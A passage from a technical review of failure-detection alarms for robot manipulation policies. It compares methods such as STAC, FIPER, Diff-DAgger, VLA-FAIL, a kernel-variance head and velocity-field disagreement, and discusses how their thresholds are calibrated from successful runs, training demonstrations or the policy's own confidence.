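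Römer, Kobras and colleagues tried a constant threshold and a band like FAIL-Detect's, but got their best results from a third type that treats each time step separately. This makes the alarm more sensitive, because a run has many chances to cross the threshold. With 12 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 46% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. Real time steps aren't independent, so the actual figure would be lower, but the threshold no longer limits the false-alarm rate for the whole run.

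### How many failures the alarms detect

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on simulated tasks that included pushing a T-shaped block and closing a box with two robots, and on a real robot pushing a chair. FIPER's tests covered sorting and stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block in simulation, and folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing the chair on real robots. In the surgical study by Huang, Cai and colleagues, the simulated tasks were picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and the real robot's tasks were retracting synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt. The study's detector uses a world model, a network trained on demonstrations to model how the camera view changes in response to the robot's commands. The score measures how unusual the actual view is, given the preceding views and commands.

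| Study and setting | Successes used per task | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues, closing a box | 50 | 99% | 6% |
| Agia and colleagues, pushing a real chair | 10 | 80% | 10% |
| Römer, Kobras and colleagues, step-by-step threshold | 50 simulated, 10 real | 92% | 35% |
| Römer, Kobras and colleagues, band for the whole run | 50 simulated, 10 real | 72% | 16% |
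| Huang, Cai and colleagues, wrist camera | 19 | 96% | 2.5% |
| Huang, Cai and colleagues, fixed camera | 19 | 46% | 0% |

FAIL-Detect used 97 to 989 successful runs per task in simulation and 14 to 30 on real robots. The simulated tasks were placing a nut on a peg, moving a can, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two arms, and the real ones were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. The reported averages use whichever score did best, and identifying that score required failed runs.

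STAC's results depend heavily on how the policy fails. In tests where the policy mostly failed by sticking to a wrong plan, STAC detected 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a commercial AI model that analyzes video of the run, which raised the figure to 93%. On FIPER's five tasks, STAC detected 52% of failures on average.

Some of the detections may occur only because failed runs last longer. STAC's score can only grow, so a run that times out tends to reach a high total. Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared running totals with recent windows and concluded that running totals distinguish failures mainly by their length. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm after an average successful run would have finished.

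*EgoOddball* (2026) tests this explanation on FIPER with a clock that raises an alarm when a run lasts longer than 95% of the successful calibration runs. On block sorting, the clock detected 56% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 16%. Its balanced accuracy was 70%, compared with FIPER's published 66%. However, in 57% of failed runs, FIPER raised an alarm before the clock's time limit, when there may still have been time to intervene. On block stacking, the clock never raised an alarm, so run length can't explain FIPER's results in general.

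The surgical study gives the best evidence that a few successful runs can be enough for a useful alarm. The wrist-camera result also held up when the team trained the detector four times from different random starting points, with an average of 93% of failures detected and 4.7% false alarms. However, the failures that the team induced were easier to detect than the 90 that the policy produced by itself. The alarm detected 99% of the former and 88% of the latter.

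The same study shows that successful runs alone can't distinguish a good score from a bad one. Huang, Cai and colleagues calibrated a range of scores on the same 19 successes per task. A score based on the world model's uncertainty about the fixed-camera view gave one false alarm in 80 successful test runs and detected 5 of 320 failures. Their main score with the wrist camera gave two false alarms and detected 306 failures. Judged on successes alone, the nearly useless first score looks slightly better. An engineer might prefer the wrist camera because it is closer to the instrument's tip, but only the failed runs showed how much that mattered.

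### What FIPER's guarantee covers

If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the probability of an alarm at any time during it is at most δ, the tolerated false-alarm rate (FIPER, Proposition 1). In the proof, each score has a threshold that such a run crosses with probability at most δ. An alarm requires both scores to be above their thresholds, which can't be more likely than either score being above its own, so the same limit applies to the alarm. If either score alone could trigger the alarm, the limit would be 2δ.

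The proposition applies to the constant threshold and the band, but not to the step-by-step threshold that gave the 92% detection rate. Even the band exceeded its target in the experiments. Its false-alarm rate averaged 16% over targets from 1% to 10%, which average 5.5%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues attribute this to changed conditions in many test runs, such as blocks of a different size, which the proposition doesn't cover. They also used the same successful runs to train the novelty network and to set its threshold. A network makes smaller errors on runs it was trained on, so this probably made the threshold too low.

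The headline results also depended on failures because Römer, Kobras and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that performed best across the test tasks. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparison is fair, but an engineer with only successful runs couldn't make those choices this way.

The paper gives no limit on missed failures, on the grounds that deriving one would require failure data. The conformal argument relies on ranking a new run among earlier runs of the same kind, and successful runs don't determine where a failed run would rank. For example, a run in which the policy confidently puts an object in the wrong place can have a lower STAC score than most successful runs.

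The same argument does limit misses when it is applied to failed runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the share of unsafe situations that get no warning below ε with as few as 1/ε data points, or 20 for a 5% limit, and applies the method to a driver-warning system and a robot that grasps objects. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses 25 unsafe flights to control the miss rate of a quadcopter's warning system, and adding safe flights reduced the false alarms. These numbers are similar to the 19 successes in the surgical study, so the objection to using failures is less about how many are needed than about the danger of producing them and whether they represent future failures.

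### From an alarm to a probability

The same alarm can indicate very different risks, depending on how often the policy fails. Suppose the alarm sounds in 5% of successful runs and 70% of failed ones. The table compares 1,000 runs of a policy that fails 10% of the time with 1,000 runs of one that fails 1% of the time.

| | 10% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 70 | 7 |
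| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Chance of failure after an alarm | 61% | 12% |
| Chance of failure without an alarm | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The threshold could be the same in both cases, because the successful runs that determine it could be the same. If an alarm stops the robot, about seven in eight stops of the more reliable policy interrupt a run that would have succeeded. For this reason, *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

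Counting alarms in unlabelled runs can narrow the range of possible probabilities. If at most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, then false alarms can occur in at most 5% of all runs. When alarms sound in a share A of all runs, it follows that

P(failure given alarm) ≥ 1 − 0.05 / A

For the policy that fails 10% of the time, alarms sound in 11.5% of runs, and the formula gives a probability of at least 56%. For the policy that fails 1% of the time, alarms sound in 5.65% of runs, and the probability is at least 11%. These minimums are close to the true values of 61% and 12%, and calculating them requires no labelled failures.

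However, the bound applies to alarms on average and doesn't give a separate probability for each run. It also holds only if the false-alarm rate stays below 5% in the robot's current conditions. If the rate had risen to 16%, as it did on average for FIPER's band, alarms in 11.5% of runs could occur without any failures. Measuring A precisely enough to tell 11.5% from 5.65% would take a few hundred runs.

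### Who decides that a run succeeded

Picking out the successful runs also identifies the failures, so this approach still requires labelling runs, but it avoids having to provoke failures or wait for enough of them.

Judging a run can involve more than checking whether the robot completed the task, so Agia and colleagues also removed successful runs with jerky motion by hand. If the robot damages the lids while closing a box and that run stays in the calibration set, the detector will treat the damage as normal.

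Xu and colleagues found that when real robots ran in unfamiliar conditions, thresholds set in familiar ones sometimes flagged every successful run. They noted that many of these runs were slow or jerky and suggested that perhaps they should count as failures. That may be right, but evaluators have to decide this before they see the scores, because relabelling flagged successes as failures afterwards would make any detector look better.

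Including failures in the calibration data by mistake can make an alarm much less sensitive. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold while the robot is in service. On one set of simulated tasks, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8% and detected 94% of failures when it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs. When it adjusted the threshold after every run, the high scores of failed runs pushed the threshold up, so the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5% but the monitor detected only 29% of failures.

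False alarms rose significantly when Agia and colleagues calibrated STAC on the training demonstrations, which don't need this judging because they are already known to be successful.

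## The view that the training demonstrations are enough

If the training demonstrations were enough to calibrate a failure-risk score, a team would not have to run the policy to do it. The demonstrations also show which situations the policy was trained on. A team that retrains its policy every week could score the same demonstrations with each new version instead of collecting new runs to reset the alarm threshold.

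Engineers can use the training demonstrations to define a risk score, by comparing new situations with those in the demonstrations, or to set the threshold at which an alarm sounds. The evidence is much stronger for the first use than for the second, and neither gives a probability of failure.

### A threshold from the training loss

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use the demonstrations for both purposes. Their robot asks an expert to take over when it is uncertain, then learns from what the expert does. The robot runs a diffusion policy, which turns noise into actions much as a flow-matching policy does. Training adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and the network learns to remove it, with its squared error as the training loss.

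The same loss serves as the failure-risk score:

1. After each round of training, compute the loss for every moment in the demonstrations, averaged over 512 random draws of noise.
2. Choose a high quantile of these losses as the threshold, usually the 99th percentile.
3. During a run, let the policy plan its actions, add noise to the plan and compute the loss in the same way.
4. Call the expert if the loss exceeds the threshold at K checks in a row, where K is 1 or 2.

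The loss should be high in unfamiliar scenes, because the network was not trained on them. It should stay low where the demonstrations show several valid ways to act, because the network has learned all of them.

Lee and colleagues tested the alarm in simulation on policies that succeeded about half the time, with 100 runs per task. In one version of the block-pushing task, the policy learned from two experts who turned the block in opposite directions.

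| Task | Quantile | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 99% | 88% | 23% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 99% | 83% | 8% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, two experts | 90% | 100% | 48% |
| Plugging in a charger | 99% | 68% | 18% |

The alarm is informative, but its false-alarm rate bears little relation to the chosen quantile. The quantile applies to each moment separately, as FIPER's step-by-step threshold does. In the block-pushing task, the policy makes a new plan every two steps and an expert needs about 66 steps, so a run involves about 33 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 28% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. The measured rate was 8% with one expert and 48% with two, even though the alarm in the two-expert case required two high losses in a row. The demonstrations don't show which quantile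 would give a rate of, say, 5%.

The losses in steps 1 and 3 also measure slightly different things, because the loss is computed on the expert's actions in the demonstrations and on the policy's own plan during a run. The threshold is probably also too low, because the network was trained on the data used to set it, as with FIPER's novelty score.

A threshold set from demonstrations can also be too high. Lee and colleagues compared their method with an alarm based on the disagreement among five policies, which also takes its threshold from the training data. In the two-expert task, this alarm detected only 29% of failures. They explain that the five policies disagreed about which way to turn the block even in familiar situations, so the scores on the demonstrations were already high.

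False alarms matter less in this application than in most. An unnecessary call to the expert produces a demonstration the robot didn't need, while a missed failure can take the robot far from any useful situation. The requested demonstrations helped more than the same number collected in advance. On a real robot, they raised success from 12 to 16 out of 20 attempts at stacking cubes, and from 16 to 19 out of 20 at putting bread in a toaster. These results are good evidence for using the score to choose what to teach a robot next, but an alarm that stops a robot at work needs a known false-alarm rate.

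Agia and colleagues tested almost the same score on their box-closing task, with a threshold set from 50 successful runs. It detected every failure and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks differ and Agia and colleagues summed the loss over each run. Still, it suggests that the threshold is a bigger problem than the score.

### Distance from the average demonstration

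VLA-FAIL, the system that Seligmann and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the demonstrations only to define a score. Just before its output layer, a VLA model represents each future action in a chunk by a list of numbers, called features. Seligmann and colleagues compute the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these features over all the demonstrations, separately for each position in the chunk. If a new observation produces features f, its squared Mahalanobis distance is

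d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This measures how far f lies from the mean, relative to how much the demonstrations vary in that direction. A deviation of 5 contributes 25 to d² if the standard deviation in that direction is 1, but 0.25 if the standard deviation is 10. The score is the largest d² at any position in the chunk.

In a flow-matching policy, the features also depend on the random noise from which the chunk starts. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by always computing the features from the same noise at the first flow-matching step, where the noise does not yet depend on the observation. In a test with a different novelty score, switching to random noise from all steps reduced the area under the score's precision–recall curve, a measure of ranking for which 1 is perfect, from 0.73 to 0.49 for the policy π0.5.

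VLA-FAIL's second score doesn't use the demonstrations. Like STAC, it checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap, but it compares single plans instead of large batches. It divides the difference by the distance the robot plans to cover, because a one-centimetre error matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. It also averages over time, so a single change of plan has little effect. Together, the two scores add about 3 milliseconds to the 136 milliseconds that one of the tested policies takes to plan a chunk.

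VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two scores exceeds its threshold. In the real-robot tests, both thresholds came from 20 successful runs per task, so VLA-FAIL isn't a demonstrations-only method, although its Mahalanobis score itself needs no runs. If each score has a 5% false-alarm target, the combined alarm's false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%.

In these tests, a score could rank runs well and still make a poor alarm. On a block-handling task with the policy X-VLA, the Mahalanobis score had an area of 0.83 under the precision–recall curve, but its alarm detected only 7% of failures. Seligmann and colleagues point out that with so few calibration runs, one unusual success can raise the threshold considerably. Adding the second score increased detection to 52% without any false alarms. On a drawer task with π0.5, however, the combined alarm flagged 33% of successful runs. Both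 scores can also miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### The kernel-variance head

A Mahalanobis distance treats all the demonstrations as a single cluster. If they form two separate groups, the mean may lie in the empty space between them, and a situation at the mean would count as perfectly familiar. Keller and colleagues avoid this by comparing each situation with individual demonstrations. Their kernel-variance head is a four-step calculation attached to a trained policy without changing it.

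1. **Embed the demonstrations.** The policy processes observations from its training demonstrations, and the engineer records its embedding of each one. One version of the head averages the network's final representations of each of the two camera images and of the instruction, then adds eight numbers for the robot's position. This gives 3 × 960 + 8 = 2,888 numbers. A second version takes 480 numbers from the part of the network that generates actions, at the ninth of its ten flow-matching steps and always from the same initial noise.
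2. **Whiten the embeddings.** This rescales them so that they vary about equally in every direction. If x is an embedding, x̄ the mean and Σ the covariance, the whitened version is z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − x̄). Before whitening, the first version keeps only the 512 directions in which the embeddings vary most. Both versions also pull the estimated covariance slightly towards equal variation in all directions, because estimates from limited data are noisy.
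3. **Measure similarity.** A Gaussian kernel gives two whitened embeddings a similarity of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

4. **Compute the conditional variance.** For a new situation z, the score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

Here k(z) lists the similarities between z and each demonstration observation, and K contains the similarities among those observations. The small number λ (0.001 or 0.01) keeps the calculation stable. The matrix inverse prevents double counting, so ten nearly identical demonstrations lower the variance much less than ten demonstrations of different but equally relevant situations.

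The length ℓ determines how near a demonstration has to be to count. The first version sets ℓ from the spacing of the demonstrations. With 1,437 demonstrations, the similarity is 0.5 at the typical distance from a demonstration to its 38th nearest neighbour.

A one-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Suppose that there are two demonstrations, at positions 0 and 3, with ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.01. For a situation halfway between them, the similarity to each is exp(−1.125) = 0.325, and the similarity between the two demonstrations is exp(−4.5) = 0.011. The variance is therefore

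u(1.5) = 1 − 2 × 0.325² / (1 + 0.01 + 0.011) = 0.79

The table compares this with other positions, and with the variance after someone adds a third demonstration at 1.5.

| Position | Squared Mahalanobis distance, two demonstrations | Variance, two demonstrations | Variance, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

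The Mahalanobis distance is zero at 1.5, where there are no demonstrations, but the kernel variance there is high. The new demonstration reduces the variance almost to zero at its own position and halves it at 0.5, but does not change it far away.

The head needs no outcomes because its formula comes from Gaussian process regression, which estimates an unknown function from its values at a few points. The estimate depends on those values, but for a given kernel its uncertainty depends only on where the points lie. Labelling each demonstration with "success", "failure" or a joint angle would therefore not change u(z). For the same reason, a policy that always succeeded and one that always failed would get the same scores if their embeddings were the same.

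Although the variance lies between 0 and 1, it isn't a probability of failure. Doubling ℓ in the example would lower it from 0.79 to 0.15 without any change in the robot or the task. Keller and colleagues use the score for ranking and don't claim that it gives calibrated failure probabilities.

The method assumes that the policy's embeddings keep unfamiliar situations apart from familiar ones, but nothing in the policy's training ensures this. If the network maps a cracked jar and an intact one to the same numbers, no later calculation can separate them. Outcomes may also have influenced the method indirectly, because Keller and colleagues chose the embeddings and settings informally, keeping the variants that performed well in exploratory experiments.

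### Computing cost

The main attraction of the head is its price. Keller and colleagues compared it with the disagreement score of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, which requires a second policy, in a study where SmolVLA received new demonstrations over 15 rounds. These are the times on one graphics processor, excluding the training of the main policy:

| Score | Minutes per round | Minutes to score 500 starting positions |
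|---|---|---|
| Kernel head, camera and instruction embeddings | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Kernel head, action embeddings | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 43.8 | 38.8 |

Retraining the second policy took 34.8 of the 43.8 minutes per round, and its initial training took about four hours. Over 15 rounds, the faster head needed about 15 minutes and the two-policy score about 15 hours. The time saved should be larger for bigger policies, since training a second policy takes more compute as policies grow, but the head's matrix calculation doesn't.

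The work in that calculation grows with the cube of the number of observations. For decisions made before a run starts, Keller and colleagues used only the first observation of each demonstration, at most about 1,500 in total, and the fit took less than a second. A head that scores situations during a run also needs observations from later moments, or it would treat every normal grasp as unfamiliar. Taking every tenth frame from 379 demonstrations gave about 10,000 observations, which required roughly 300 times as much work. This was still practical, but much larger data sets would require approximations that Keller and colleagues did not test.

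### What happened when STAC used demonstrations

The most direct test of this view is Agia and colleagues' trial of STAC with a threshold set from demonstrations. Only the source of the threshold changed, and false alarms rose significantly. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for this trial, so the size of the increase is unknown.

Agia and colleagues attribute the result to covariate shift. A policy learns from situations the expert reached, but in a run it has to act in situations its own actions produce. A small error takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, where the policy has less training and makes larger errors. Those errors take the robot further away.

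A worst case shows how fast errors can accumulate. Suppose that a policy on the expert's path makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that it acts wrongly at every step after its first mistake. In a run of T steps, a mistake at the first step leads to T wrong steps, one at the second step leads to T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

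With ε = 0.001, this is about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 steps and 20 in a run of 200. On the expert's recorded situations, the same policy would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps. Real policies often recover from small errors, so mistakes usually grow more slowly with run length, but testing on the recordings still underestimates them.

Successful runs also drift from the demonstrations. A robot may approach a cup from an odd angle, correct itself and finish the task, producing higher scores along the way than the expert's demonstrations would. Even a moderate difference in scores can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the highest score in each demonstration follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so a threshold of 13.3 flags 5% of demonstrations. If the highest scores in successful runs have a mean of 12 and the same spread, the threshold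 flags 26% of them. A conformal threshold set on fresh demonstrations would keep its guarantee only for further demonstrations by the same expert, not for the robot's own runs, which are the ones that need monitoring.

Demonstrations can also differ from runs in more obvious ways. Agia and colleagues trained their chair-pushing policy on 15 videos of people, using software to extract their hand movements, so the demonstrations involved no robot.

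### Held-out and reused data

A threshold set from the training demonstrations can be wrong because the policy has already trained on them and because its own runs drift away from them. Most remedies address only the first problem.

The simplest option is to keep some demonstrations out of training and set the threshold on those. Guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 held-out demonstrations. Agia and colleagues trained their box-closing policy on 50 demonstrations, so holding out 19 would have removed 38% of the training data. They had only 15 for the chair task, which is too few. The resulting threshold would suit expert demonstrations that the policy hasn't seen, but a successful run that strays from the expert's path could still exceed it.

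Leave-one-out scoring uses all the data. The engineer scores each demonstration against a reference set made up of all the others. The three demonstrations in the kernel example show why the scored demonstration has to be removed from the set. Each has a variance of about 0.01 when it is in the reference set, and a threshold at that level would flag almost everything except exact repeats. Scored against the other two, they get 0.89, 0.79 and 0.89. A threshold of 0.89 would accept a situation at 0.5 and flag one at 6, which seems reasonable.

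Agia and colleagues scored successful runs this way for some of the rival detectors in their study, leaving out a whole run at a time. Leaving out single moments would achieve little, because neighbouring moments are nearly identical. However, removing a demonstration from the reference set does not remove it from the policy's training, which may have shaped the embeddings to fit it. Avoiding that would require retraining the policy without each group of demonstrations in turn. With five groups, that means training five extra policies, when the kernel head was supposed to avoid training one, and it would not remove the drift.

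*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, the 2025 work on quadcopters, obtains a guarantee without holding out any data. Its warning system compares a new state with states from flights that a person has marked as unsafe, and gives a warning if the nearest one is close enough. Each marked state serves both as a reference for this comparison and as calibration data. To set the threshold, the method treats the new state like the n marked ones and finds the distance from each of the n + 1 states to its nearest neighbour among the others. The usual conformal argument about ranks then gives an upper limit on the share of unsafe states that get no warning.

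A set of demonstrations would have the same symmetry, but the guarantee would then limit how often a new demonstration seemed unfamiliar, not how many failures were missed.

Reducing the drift itself takes data from the policy's own runs. In Diff-DAgger, the expert takes over in situations the robot has reached by itself, and those situations are added to the training data. Lee and colleagues then retrain the policy and reset the threshold, so the demonstrations gradually cover more of what the policy encounters. But an expert must be available while the robot runs. The method also relies on knowing whether a run has succeeded, because the expert steps in automatically if the robot has neither finished the task nor asked for help by the time limit.

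## The view that the policy's own confidence and disagreement are enough

The probability a policy gives its chosen action is evidence of how firmly its training has settled what to do. So is whether the plan stays the same when an engineer rewords the instruction, switches to a separately trained copy of the policy or adds a little noise to the network. None of these checks requires an expert to be present.

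Action probabilities are the obvious candidates for a risk score calibrated without labels, because they already lie between 0 and 1. Measures of disagreement aren't confined to that range. They can rank situations, but researchers have used runs with known outcomes to turn them into alarms.

### Reading confidence from action tokens

VLA models that work like language models divide the range of each movement into bins, called action tokens, and give every bin a probability. OpenVLA picks seven tokens per action: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

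confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7

A policy that gives 0.99 to its gripper token and 0.75 to each of the other six has a confidence of 0.78. Zollo and Zemel treat this number as the chance that the whole run will succeed. Training doesn't guarantee this, since the policy only learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. The hope is that a policy gives high probabilities in situations like those in its training data and usually succeeds there.

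They tested four models on four groups of LIBERO tasks, plus compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of the groups, for a total of 22 settings with 500 runs each. They read the confidence before the robot moved. The table shows some of the best and worst results. Its last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the setting's actual success rate.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant forecast |
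|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, different objects | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, different objects | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| NORA, different goals | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, different layouts | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, different objects | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

An ECE of about 0.05 without labels is the best evidence for this view as it applies to probabilities. But the errors elsewhere are large and go in both directions. UniVLA must have been underconfident, because a policy that succeeds 97.2% of the time has almost no room for overconfidence. OpenVLA's result on the long tasks is consistent with an average confidence of about 91% in a policy that failed nearly half the time. Without outcomes, an engineer would not know whether to raise or lower the confidence scores.

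The constant forecast had the better Brier score in all 22 settings. The comparison is unfair because the constant forecast requires knowing the success rate. But it shows that the differences in confidence between runs carried too little information to make up for the errors in scale.

Even the way the token probabilities are combined affects calibration. Using the highest probability instead of the mean lowers UniVLA's ECE over its four groups from 0.123 to 0.049 but raises OpenVLA's from 0.170 to 0.251. Predicting certain success for every run would give similar figures, and that prediction suits UniVLA only because it rarely fails. An engineer needs run outcomes to know which method suits a new policy.

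### Rewording the instruction

"Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" mean the same thing, but a VLA model may respond to them with different probabilities. In Zollo and Zemel's prompt ensemble, a language model writes 20 rewordings of the instruction, the policy computes its confidence under each one, and the average replaces the original confidence score. The robot still acts on the original instruction, and the method doesn't require knowing whether any run succeeded.

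Across 12 settings, this reduced the ECE by about 20% on average. Nearly all of the gain came from OpenVLA, whose ECE fell by an average of 26% over nine settings, including from 0.088 to 0.053 on tasks with different layouts. For the other three policies the average reduction was 3%, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly. OpenVLA's ECE also fell with two other sets of rewordings, and using more rewordings generally helped.

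The rewordings often changed the planned action as well as the confidence. OpenVLA's first movement matched the original in all six movement tokens only 10% to 43% of the time, depending on the task group, though most of the differences were small. The ensemble therefore averages the policy's confidence in somewhat different actions to predict the outcome of one of them.

Averaging across wordings can remove errors that depend on the wording, but not an error that all the wordings share. A policy that is 30 points overconfident under every wording will still be 30 points overconfident after averaging. Only three of the 12 averaged scores had a better Brier score than the constant forecast, by at most 0.001.

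Correcting a shared error takes labels. Ordinary Platt scaling fits one S-shaped curve to the overall confidence. Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE of one action dimension could be twice that of another, so they fit a separate curve to each:

P(success) = (1/7) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d)

Here p_d is the probability of the chosen token in dimension d, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped curve. This method, action-wise Platt scaling, learns 14 numbers instead of two. Zollo and Zemel fitted them on 20% of the runs in each setting, or 100 labelled runs, and tested them on the rest. The ECE was consistently lower than with a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, the method can also change how runs rank, because it can give more weight to the dimensions that matter for success.

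### From mutual information to velocity fields

Flow-matching policies have no action tokens, so Römer, Seeliger and colleagues instead measure how much separately trained policies disagree. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), starts from the entropy-based definition of epistemic uncertainty, also called the mutual information between the action and the choice of policy.

Let p₁ to p_M be the distributions of action chunks that M policies produce in the same situation, and let p̄ be their average. The mutual information is then

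I = (1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The average distribution p̄ is awkward to work with, but the divergence from an average is never larger than the average of the divergences. So

I ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

and it is enough to compare the policies in pairs.

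The bound can be loose. Suppose one policy passes an obstacle on the left 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. The mutual information is 0.53 bits and the bound is 1.27 bits. At 99% and 1%, they are 0.92 and 3.25 bits. With two policies, the mutual information can never exceed 1 bit, but the bound has no upper limit. Both measures still put these two cases in the same order, which is enough for ranking.

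What remains is to compute the divergence between two flow-matching policies. Such a policy turns noise into a plan over a "flow time" s that runs from 0 to 1. Its velocity field v(x, s) gives the direction and speed at which the network moves a partly finished chunk x. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues prove that, for ideal velocity fields,

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × E‖v₁(x, s) − v₂(x, s)‖² ds

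where E is an average over the partly finished chunks of policy 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Both policies start from the same noise, so their divergence is zero at s = 0. The final divergence is therefore the sum of its changes along the way.
2. The flow moves probability around without creating or destroying any. It follows that the divergence changes at the rate E[(v₁ − v₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂)], where ∇log p points towards chunks that are more probable at that flow time.
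3. These policies learn from straight paths between noise and actions, for which ∇log p = (s v − x)/(1 − s). Both gradients refer to the same x, so x cancels and their difference is s/(1 − s) × (v₁ − v₂).
4. Putting this into the rate from step 2 gives the squared difference in the formula.

Unlike a plain comparison of plans, the formula gives more weight to the same gap when both policies are precise. If two policies produce normally distributed actions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/2σ². A gap of 1 cm then gives a divergence of 0.5 if σ is 1 cm, but 12.5 if σ is 2 mm.

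The calculation uses the ten steps the policy already takes. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway and 9 at the last, so disagreement about a nearly finished plan counts most. Training several large policies from scratch would take too much compute, so the team fine-tuned one base policy twice on the same data in different random orders.

The table shows how well several scores ranked LIBERO's ten long tasks by success rate. As before, a value of 1 means that tasks with higher scores always had lower success rates.

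| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Spread of the policies' plans, treated as a normal distribution | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between the policies' plans | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Action-chunk entropy of one policy | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

VFD ranks the tasks best for all three policies, although its lead on X-VLA is small. FastWAM, which also learns to predict video, is the hardest case, with two of the other scores tending to be higher on the tasks where the policy did better. The team deliberately included three of the ten tasks in the policies' initial training, so VFD may partly be detecting which tasks a policy has practised. Keller and colleagues found that their kernel variance ranks tasks about as well with only one policy.

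VFD also responded when only the language changed. As the team reworded the ten instructions more drastically, VFD tracked the fall in SmolVLA's success rate more steadily than the other scores did.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues turned the VFD score into an alarm by taking the highest score from each of 20 successful runs per task, or 10 on the real robot, and setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. The alarm therefore depended on successful runs as well as the policies' own scores. The team then tested it on 200 simulated runs of pushing a T-shaped block, 1,800 runs on altered LIBERO-Plus tasks, and 152 runs on a real robot with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit, in the background.

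Balanced accuracy averaged 72% over the three settings, 8 points above the best rival. This table compares the alarms in the two settings with altered scenes:

| Score | LIBERO-Plus: failures detected | LIBERO-Plus: false alarms | Real robot: failures detected | Real robot: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 92% | 34% | 60% | 13% |
| FAIL-Detect's novelty score | 99% | 63% | 90% | 51% |
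| FIPER's novelty score | 99% | 65% | 98% | 60% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 75% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| STAC | 65% | 25% | 4% | 17% |

VFD raises fewer false alarms than the novelty scores. Across all three settings, it raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for FAIL-Detect's score and 54% for FIPER's. A piece of fruit in the background makes the camera image unfamiliar, but two policies may still plan the same movement.

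A threshold at the 90th percentile should give a false-alarm rate of about 10%. In the block-pushing task, where conditions did not change, the rate was 11%, but the alarm detected only 38% of failures. On LIBERO-Plus, where the thresholds came from the unaltered tasks, the false-alarm rate was more than three times the target. Detection on the real robot varied between tasks, from 86% of failures when placing a bowl on a plate to 30% when putting a toy brick in a drawer.

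Because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, these results don't show that VFD ranks runs better than the novelty scores do. A novelty score could rank the altered runs well and still flag most of them if its threshold was set using only familiar scenes.

### Adding noise to a single policy

The second policy accounts for most of VFD's overhead. On the real robot, planning a chunk takes 170 milliseconds, and the standard two-policy version of VFD adds 89. Using four policies instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but it also increased the added time to 251 milliseconds and required training two more policies.

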